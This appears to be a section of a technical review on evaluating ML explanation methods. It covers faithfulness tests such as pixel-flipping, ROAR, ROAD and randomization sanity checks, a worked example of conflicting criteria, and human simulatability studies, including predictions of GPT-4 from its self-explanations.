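Participants without explanations were right 67.8% of the time, and those who saw the oracle's highlighting both while learning and while answering were right 75.6% of the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.249), but Im and colleagues note that the study was too small to detect modest improvements. The groups differed more in their written answers, where 41.7% of the people who saw the oracle's explanations described how one of the classifiers reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. But participants interpreted the oracle's highlighting in widely different ways. Even when a short, accurate rule exists for a set of explanations, people may not find it by looking at them. This supports ExSum's practice of writing the rule down, but it does not show how much people gain from reading one.

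### The work of writing rules, and attempts to automate it

Zewe reports that writing rules can take hours of human work. Zhou and colleagues have released software to make it easier. *ExSum Package Documentation* describes an interface for models that sort texts into two classes. The interface recalculates the scores after every change and shows what they would be without the selected rule. It can also tune a rule's range automatically. For example, if the user asks for 90% validity, it widens the range in small steps until the rule reaches that target.

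Tuning does not help with the harder step of deciding which properties of a word the rules can mention. The authors chose these by hand, and if a pattern depends on anything else, such as irony, it can show up in the scores only as low sharpness. Choosing suitable properties would probably be even harder for images, where the features are pixels or regions without obvious names. The framework's lead author told Zewe that AI could speed up the process, but that some human involvement is crucial because people have to understand the explanations.

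*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar test for the inside of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The system groups neurons that play similar roles and computes two sets of attributions for each group. One shows how much each word or word fragment in the input contributed to the group's activity, and the other shows how much the group contributed to each possible next word. A language model describes the pattern in these attributions in ordinary language. A second language model then predicts the attributions from the description and the texts alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual attributions.

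Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones for eight groups of neurons involved in questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For the input attributions, the average correlation was 0.78 with human descriptions and 0.77 with the language model's. For the contributions to the next word, it was 0.65 with human descriptions and 0.81 with the language model's. The language model may have had an advantage, because the system generates several descriptions for each group, scores them on the texts it used to write them, and keeps the best. ExSum's final test, by contrast, uses new inputs.

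The correlation replaces ExSum's three scores with one. The second model has to predict a number for every word, so a description that is vague or applies to only a few words tends to score badly. An explainer that always outputs zero cannot get a perfect score, because a correlation is undefined when one set of numbers never varies. But the dictionary explainer would still score very well, so the test does not replace a faithfulness check. Predictions that are all half the true values also correlate perfectly with them, so the score does not show whether the predicted attributions are the right size. The reader in this test is a language model, so a high score does not establish that a person could use the description equally well.

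## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

An explainer that looked words up in a sentiment dictionary could get perfect ExSum scores without running the model. Detecting this requires a faithfulness test that uses the model's outputs. Most such tests change the input, run the model again, and compare the new score with what the explanation implied. For example, if "charming" has a large positive attribution in a film review, deleting the word should lower the score. Simulatability tests also change the input, but they require a simulator to predict the result.

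*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a common version for images, called pixel-flipping. This method removes pixels in order, from the most to the least relevant according to the explanation, and records the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation. Averaging the resulting curves over a dataset gives an overall estimate of the explainer's faithfulness.

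### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of this kind differ in three choices. They write the faithfulness of an explanation e as

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], taken over the comparisons ω

- The **comparisons** ω are the changed inputs, such as the text without its three highest-ranked words, or without a random set of words.
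- The **assessment** ℓ specifies which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in the score.
- The **aggregation** A combines the assessments into one number, usually their mean.

They call this formula the faithfulness functional. It applies to attributions and rationales, and only to tests that leave the model unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted them into three groups. The table shows six of the eight. In the table, s(x) is the model's score for its original output (for example, the probability of the class it chose), φ is the list of attributions, R is a rationale, and Tₖ is the set of the k features with the highest attributions.

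| Group | Measure | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | mean of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random changes I | Low |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | correlation between Σ φⱼ over S and s(x) − s(x without S), for random sets S of n features | High |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | High |
| Dependence | AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | mean of s(x) − s(x without Tₖ) for k = 0, …, L | High |
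| Retained support | Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | Low |
| Retained support | Insertion | mean of s(Tₖ alone) as k increases | High |

Correspondence measures treat attributions as predictions of how much the score will change. If each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), φ·I is the sum of the removed features' attributions, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined a less strict measure called faithfulness correlation. It measures only whether larger sums go with larger falls in the score, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change it.

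An explanation does well on dependence measures if removing its features lowers the model's score, and on measures of retained support if those features alone keep the score high. The other two tests in the scheme add random noise to features instead of removing them. An explanation does well on one if noise in the important features changes the score a lot, and on the other if noise in the remaining features changes it little.

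As with occlusion and SHAP, running the model "without" a feature requires choosing what to replace it with. Bhatt and colleagues mention three options: a baseline input for which the model's output is close to zero, the average of the training data, and values learned by a generative model.

### A worked reversal

Suppose a model's score starts at 0, rises by 0.8 if feature a or b (or both) is present, and rises by 0.2 if feature c is present. With all three present, the score is 1.0. One explanation gives the rationale {a} and another gives {c}.

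| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.8 | **0.2** | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.2** |

The rationale {a} is better by sufficiency, because a alone produces most of the score. But {c} is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting c lowers the score, while deleting a changes nothing as long as b is there.

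Measures that use a complete ranking of the features also disagree. Of all rankings, "a, c, b" has the highest insertion score (0.70, averaged over the four steps from no features to all three) and the lowest AOPC (0.30). Restoring a and c brings back the full score, but deleting them leaves b, which keeps the score at 0.8. The ranking "a, b, c" has the highest AOPC (0.45) but a lower insertion score (0.65).

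Even a single measure can reverse its verdict if someone changes a setting. Occlusion gives a, b and c the attributions 0, 0 and 0.2, while their Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Which of the two is more faithful depends on how many features the test removes at a time:

| Features removed at a time | Correlation: occlusion | Correlation: Shapley | Infidelity: occlusion | Infidelity: Shapley |
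|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Two | −1 | +1 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the general reason. Each way of choosing the random changes defines a different infidelity measure, and the attributions that minimize it solve a least-squares problem. LIME also solves a least-squares problem, whose weights determine its attributions. A good infidelity score may therefore mean only that the explainer and the test removed features in similar ways. The attributions that minimize infidelity can also be odd. When the test removes two features at a time, the only attributions with zero infidelity are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, although c, which gets the negative one, never lowers this model's score.

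Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result with a model of four features and three explanations of the same output. One explanation is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. In their model, as in this one, adding a feature never lowers the score, so the measures can disagree even when no feature reverses the effect of another the way "not" reverses the effect of "good".

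### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network could not use.

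This can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. The model's accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features in that order. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random removal as a control for pixel-flipping and also found that the model's score falls both because information is lost and because isolated missing pixels look unnatural.

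Text models have the same problem. A classifier that sees only masked words should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that normally trained classifiers did worse. It proposes masking random words in part of the training data, so that masked texts resemble what the model was trained on. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, and it removed the problem for fully masked ones. The tests can then run on the model that people use, but only if its developers trained it this way. For other models, *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes an extra round of fine-tuning before the evaluation.

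Another remedy is to make the changes more realistic. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for comparing the original input with counterfactuals that resemble the training data. But a realistic replacement can restore the information the test was meant to remove, for example if the rest of the sentence makes the missing word obvious.

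Some newer tests for large language models compare explainers unfairly. They hide each word to a degree that depends on its attribution, so they remove more of the text when an explainer gives high attributions to many words than when it gives them to only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by accounting for how much information each explainer's scores are expected to remove.

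None of these repairs has become standard, and researchers still report insertion and deletion scores. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) use these scores only as complementary evidence, because the baseline, the replacement values, the choice of image regions and the order of removal can all change the result. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes explanations for these scores and evaluates the explanations with two ways of altering the image, because the scores are sensitive to that choice. Optimizing explanations for a test also makes the test less useful as a check. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about explainers with a built-in evaluation measure.

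### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was to retrain the model on the damaged inputs. Their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the most important pixels (for example, the top 30%) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
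4. Repeat with other percentages, and train five networks each time to average out chance differences.

Removing the features that a good explainer ranks highest should make accuracy fall steeply. On the artificial data, ROAR exposed the bad ranking, because accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone. On three large image collections, the basic explainers, including integrated gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods clearly beat random choice, and both combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image.

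However, ROAR tests newly trained networks, not the one that the explanations describe. Suppose every picture of a horse carries two identical source tags, and the original network uses only the left one. An explainer that highlights the left tag is correct. But once ROAR has covered that tag, the new networks learn to use the right one, accuracy stays high, and the explainer appears to have failed. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR indicates whether an explainer finds the key features of the dataset, more than whether it describes a particular model. Someone who wants to know whether a hospital's model relies on a watermark needs a test of that particular model.

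Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also suggest testing many percentages of removed pixels, since accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of a redundant feature is gone.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good explainer highlights the object. Removing those pixels leaves a hole in the same place, so a retrained network can tell the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

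They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, x′ the damaged image and M the shape of the hole, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the damaged image. If the removed pixels all have a special colour, the shape can be fully recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the shape distorts the result.

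The ROAD method ("remove and debias") replaces removed pixels with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, which makes the shape of the removed area hard to detect. Earlier tests often ranked explainers differently depending on whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. With ROAD, the rankings became much more consistent. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so researchers can skip it, which saves up to 99% of the computation and lets them test the original model.

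### Randomizing the model

A third kind of test changes the model and checks whether the explanation changes with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

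Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which also computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the model. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The sizes of the attributions stayed similar after randomization, but their signs became unrelated to the original ones.

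These checks would catch the dictionary explainer, since its attributions would stay the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the checks are less suitable for ranking explainers. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in the randomization check but much better when they covered parts of the image and observed the output. They give two reasons why the check can mislead.

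First, it rewards noise. The usual measure of similarity between heatmaps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is very low. An explainer that produced new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them in the same way.

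Second, a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when layers of the network are randomized. If a patch of grass has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the layers above them, whatever weights those upper layers have, so randomizing them should leave the grass's attribution near zero. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomizing one layer may barely change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of one such network before and after randomization were clearly correlated.

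The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed. An explainer whose output doesn't change at all when the model is fully randomized can't be faithful, but a smaller change is not evidence of a worse explainer.

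### Would better tests settle the disagreement?

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The measures in one group, which come from 75 of the publications, remove or alter features in the order given by the explanation. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues call for benchmarks that show when the measures agree, and eventually for common standards.

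This call rests on the view that the tests disagree because they are still poor measures. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, considers the lack of good measures the main obstacle to using local explanations where the stakes are high. The "blame problem" is that a bad score may be due to the model rather than the explanation. In one example, LIME highlights the body of a bird. The model still recognizes a bird when those pixels are removed, so the test counts against LIME, although the model may be unreliable on damaged pictures. Tests that use retrained or randomized models have the same problem, because a retrained model may differ from the original and a randomized one may still partly work.

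Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explainers on models whose correct explanation is known. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the output are a sum of terms, each a weight times a feature's value, and these terms can serve as the correct attributions. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks with a planted trigger that switches the output to a chosen class, so researchers know which pixels are responsible. However, an explainer that works on a simple model or finds a planted trigger may still fail on the behaviour people want to understand. Akhavan Rahnama concedes this for simple models.

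Shanklin and colleagues disagree with the diagnosis. They distinguish three reasons why tests of faithfulness might conflict:

- Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is.
- They might share a general idea but make it precise in different ways.
- They might agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it.

Better validation would help in the third case, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the differences they examined belong to the second. Their main evidence is that the eight rewritten tests all judge an explanation by the model's scores but compute different quantities from them, so the tests are not better and worse measurements of the same thing. They also argue that accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, which an attribution or rationale doesn't contain. The rationale {a} could mean that a is enough for a high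 score or that the high score depends on a. In the worked example, the first claim is nearly true and the second is false. All eight of the model's possible outputs are known, so there is no measurement error to remove, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness correctly measure different properties. The bird may be a similar case, since its body could be enough for the model to recognize a bird without being necessary.

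On this view, faithfulness is "incompletely specified", and people have to complete the definition based on what they will use the explanation for. Some scores are still better than others, because once someone has fixed the claim, the comparisons and the aggregation, an explanation has a definite degree of faithfulness.

The two positions are partly compatible. The hole that reveals the class is an error under any definition of faithfulness, and ROAD's more consistent rankings suggest that such errors caused much of the earlier disagreement about images. Shanklin and colleagues' proof of reversals shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do so for real models, which other researchers have measured. Shanklin and colleagues' case against the first reason is also weaker than their case against the third. Their functional admits only tests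 that judge an explanation by the model's scores, so it doesn't cover the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation.

### What a credit-denial notice should contain

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate their view with a legal requirement. A United States lender that refuses someone credit must send them a notice with the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of the rules, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

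Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors and lists those with the largest shares in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, choosing factors this way is equivalent to maximizing a form of faithfulness correlation. Each test replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and the correlation is between the resulting fall in the score and the share of the notice's factors that are in the group.

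The purpose of the notice is a reason to choose a reference profile close to the boundary between approval and refusal, because an applicant needs to know why the application failed when a slightly better one would have passed. One of the methods suggested in the official interpretation also uses a reference near this boundary, namely applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

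Deciding how to treat interactions is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. The table compares three possible notices with two reasons each.

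| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both | Log-odds added by these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, credit inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Short history, late payments | 5 | **7** | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's method selects the first notice, as would a test of sufficiency (the last column). The second notice does better on comprehensiveness (the third column) and is more useful to an applicant who wants to improve the application. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the first notice would. But an applicant who received the first notice would have no reason to check that figure.

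Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever either factor was bad, as with a and b in the worked example, correcting just one would change nothing. The notice would mention neither, although together they hurt the applicant more than anything else. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement for the bank's ranking. They conclude that a lender who uses that ranking has to justify letting the division of the joint effect determine which reasons the applicant sees.

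## Simulatability tested with people

Simulatability tests measure whether explanations help people predict the model's output. Faithfulness tests cannot show this because they involve no reader. Simulatability tests take two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output after a particular change to the input. For example, someone who has seen the sentiment scorer's output for "not good", along with an explanation, might have to predict its output for "good".

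### Controls that a valid test needs

People can do well on such a test without learning anything from the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore used four controls:

- **A baseline without explanations.** Participants first make predictions after seeing only examples of the model's outputs, and the result is the change in accuracy once they have explanations. The GloVE user study had no such baseline.
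- **No explanations that give the answer away.** A LIME explanation contains numbers that add up to an estimate of the model's output, so a forward test has to withhold explanations of the test inputs. A counterfactual test can show the explanation of the original input, because the question is about the changed one.
- **A balance of correct and incorrect outputs.** Hase and Bansal's text model classified 81% of film reviews correctly. Someone who judged every review correctly and ignored the model would therefore predict 81% of its outputs. If the model is wrong about half of the test inputs, this strategy works only half the time. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes left the output the same, so always guessing "no change" was no better than a coin toss.
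- **A prediction for every input.** In the earlier study of anchors, students could decline to predict, and they did so far more often with anchors than with LIME. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined, their accuracy would have been about 72% with anchors and 66% with LIME, a much smaller difference than in the predictions they chose to make.

Because the same people answer the same questions twice, always with explanations the second time, practice could also improve their answers. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) used a similar design in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* and acknowledge this problem. Including a separate group that never sees explanations avoids it. *CoAX* (2026) describes a study of 335 people that includes such a group. The study also tests the other participants both with and without explanations in view,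 which helps to separate what they have learned from what they can read off the screen.

### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tested two models, one that classified film reviews and one that used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

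Besides LIME and anchors, the study included three kinds of explanation. Decision boundary explanations show a series of small edits that flips the output. Prototype explanations show the learned example that the input most resembles. Composite explanations combine the other four kinds. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold. The columns for text and tabular data combine both kinds of test, and the last two columns combine both kinds of data.

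| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data (p = 0.014), and prototypes helped in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). But with 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The prototype method is also itself a classifier, so its result is little evidence about explanations of an existing model.

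The other results do not show that the explanations were useless. The study's 2,166 responses came from only 39 tests, or about four for each combination of explanation and data. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, which includes both a serious loss and a useful gain.

In one case, the model gave a favourable verdict on a review that began "A bittersweet film" and an unfavourable one after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Only 7 of 13 answers with explanations were right. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the changed review. LIME gave only small weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the verdict would stay the same. Both explanations described the original verdict but did not indicate what would reverse it.

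Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For text, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (the 95% interval). The interval for tabular data was similar, so a modest relationship is possible in both cases. Schoenegger and colleagues found a clearer conflict between ratings and accuracy when they asked people to predict the verdicts of programs that detect machine-written text. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but their predictions got worse after they saw its explanations. They predicted best with SHAP, which they had rated lower.

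### Predicting a model and manipulating it

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, made remembering easier by giving a test question after every two training examples. They also let participants edit the training examples and immediately see how the model's output and the highlighted words changed. The 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants could not predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

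The explanations still did not improve participants' predictions. For a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% when participants saw the weights during training. For a classifier based on BERT, it was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The linear model's result is more surprising because its weights show exactly how it works.

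Participants also had to edit each review to make the model less confident in its verdict, without changing what the review said about the hotel. The explanations made a difference in this task. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and used its weights to highlight words. They also gave one group a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. The table shows the results on test reviews, where participants no longer had explanations.

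| Explanation of BERT during training | Accuracy of predictions | Verdicts flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and the word lists | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6** |

(The accuracy figures also include training reviews, where participants made their predictions before seeing the explanation. Bold marks significant differences from the group without explanations.)

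The group with the word lists flipped more than twice as many verdicts as the group without explanations, but predicted the model no better, probably partly because editing requires less knowledge. Someone who knows a few words that count towards "genuine" can add them to any review and watch the confidence change, while predicting a verdict means weighing all the words in the review against each other. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument and recommend editing tasks for future studies. These tasks test whether people know some patterns in the model's behavior, which is closer to what an ExSum rule describes than to predicting a complete output.

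The comparison favours global explanations over local ones, but it does not isolate the difference between them. The word lists came with highlighted words, and they also made the information easier to remember than a series of separate examples did.

### Global explanations with and without local ones

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) compared global explanations with a combination of global and local ones. In the study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners were recruited to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. The explanations gave scores for the influence of six concepts, such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah". A global explanation showed the distribution of these scores over many zebra pictures, while a local one showed the scores for the picture in question.

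Average accuracy was 0.69 without explanations, 0.65 with global explanations and 0.82 with both global and local explanations. The fall from 0.69 to 0.65 was significant (p = 0.03) only before correcting for multiple comparisons. Schrouff and colleagues note that the test may not have suited global explanations, because its questions were about single pictures, many of them unusual.

The rise to 0.82 is hard to interpret because participants could see the local explanation of each picture whose label they had to predict. These scores can give the answer away. Schrouff and colleagues show that, for the last layer of a classifier with two classes and a neutral starting point, a concept's score is

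score = constant × (model's output − 0.5)

where the constant is never negative. Any positive score therefore means that the output is above 0.5. The classifier in the study had 1,000 classes, so this formula does not apply exactly, but low scores could still hint that the answer was "not zebra". For one picture, of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all six scores were about zero and the classifier did not predict a zebra.

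Participants' accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.84 on pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, but only from 0.68 to 0.74 on its 11 errors, which was not a significant gain. If they had simply read off the classifier's answer, they should have improved just as much on the errors. Some participants doubted whether scores near zero meant "not zebra". The study had no group with local explanations alone, so it cannot show whether adding global ones helped.

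*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations of decision trees that predict heart disease. A local explanation gave the conditions that put one patient at high risk. A global explanation listed all the rules for high risk and showed which one applied to the patient. Each of the 49 people in the analysis read both kinds, for simpler and more complex trees, and then selected the features that were important in the model.

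Participants made more errors with global explanations than with local ones. They wrongly classified 19% of the features compared with 7% for the simpler trees, and 30% compared with 13% for the more complex ones. But they gave the two kinds of explanation similar ratings when asked whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. The study did not test whether they could predict that behavior.

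The error rates don't fairly compare how much people learned, because the correct answer after a local explanation was only the few features on one path through the tree, while after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. Those are harder to remember but more useful for predicting other patients. The wording also caused errors. When explanations used phrases like "even if not a heavy smoker" for conditions that would normally suggest a low risk, around half of the participants or more left out that feature.

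### Predicting a language model from its self-explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test in which GPT-4 explained its own answers to yes-or-no questions. The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Some explanations were chains of thought, which the model writes as reasoning before its answer. Others were post-hoc, meaning the model justified its answer after giving it.

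The researchers selected 50 questions and changed each in seven ways. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one follow-up question. The other four changes followed fixed recipes:

- Changing a premise, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would rise above the Sea of Japan if sea level were 4,000 metres higher.
- Adding one or two relevant facts to the question.
- Replacing the key term with a synonym or a more general term.
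- Replacing a word like "all" with a stronger or weaker one, such as "some".

The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often. They saw GPT-4's answer to the original question, predicted its answer to the changed one and rated their confidence. They then saw the explanation and repeated the prediction and rating. Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. The table shows the participants' accuracy. It also shows how many percentage points each judge's accuracy rose with chain-of-thought explanations on a larger set of questions.

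| Kind of change | People without explanation | People with explanation | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | +30.1 | +20.5 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +33.1 | +14.9 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | +30.0 | +18.0 |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% | +30.7 | +18.6 |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% | +21.5 | +1.0 |
| Replaced key term | 76% | 80% | +33.2 | +15.1 |
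| Stronger or weaker word | 82% | 84% | +31.1 | +23.4 |

Overall, human accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently improve predictions for both people and language models, but the evidence for people is weak. With 100 questions for each of seven kinds of change, the rise amounts to about 15 more correct answers out of 700, and accuracy fell for one kind. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The explanations raised average confidence much more clearly than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

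The kind of change affected participants' accuracy more than the explanation did. Participants predicted correctly about 80% of the time when the change added facts or altered a single word, and many reasoned that a similar question would get the same answer. In the larger set of questions, the models' answers stayed the same for 60% to 65% of these changes, so this strategy often works. Hase and Bansal balanced their questions to make it useless, but Hong and Roth did not. On the follow-up questions written by language models, participants did little better than chance, although those models were told to write questions whose answers would be easy to guess. When the change altered a premise, participants' accuracy was below 50% even with explanations, so they often had the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond.

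The participants' comments suggest why some explanations helped and others did not. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether lunch is guaranteed at school. Other explanations did not mention the condition that had changed. Some misled people: one compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous.

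### Why the judges seemed to gain so much more

The average gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 for people. Most of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, while a judge could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer.

On the questions written by GPT-4, for example, chain-of-thought explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. But the judge also answered more of the questions, 91.4% instead of 56.6%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had answered the rest by coin toss, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the original gain. The same calculation reduces the stronger judge's gain on these questions from 15 points to about 7.

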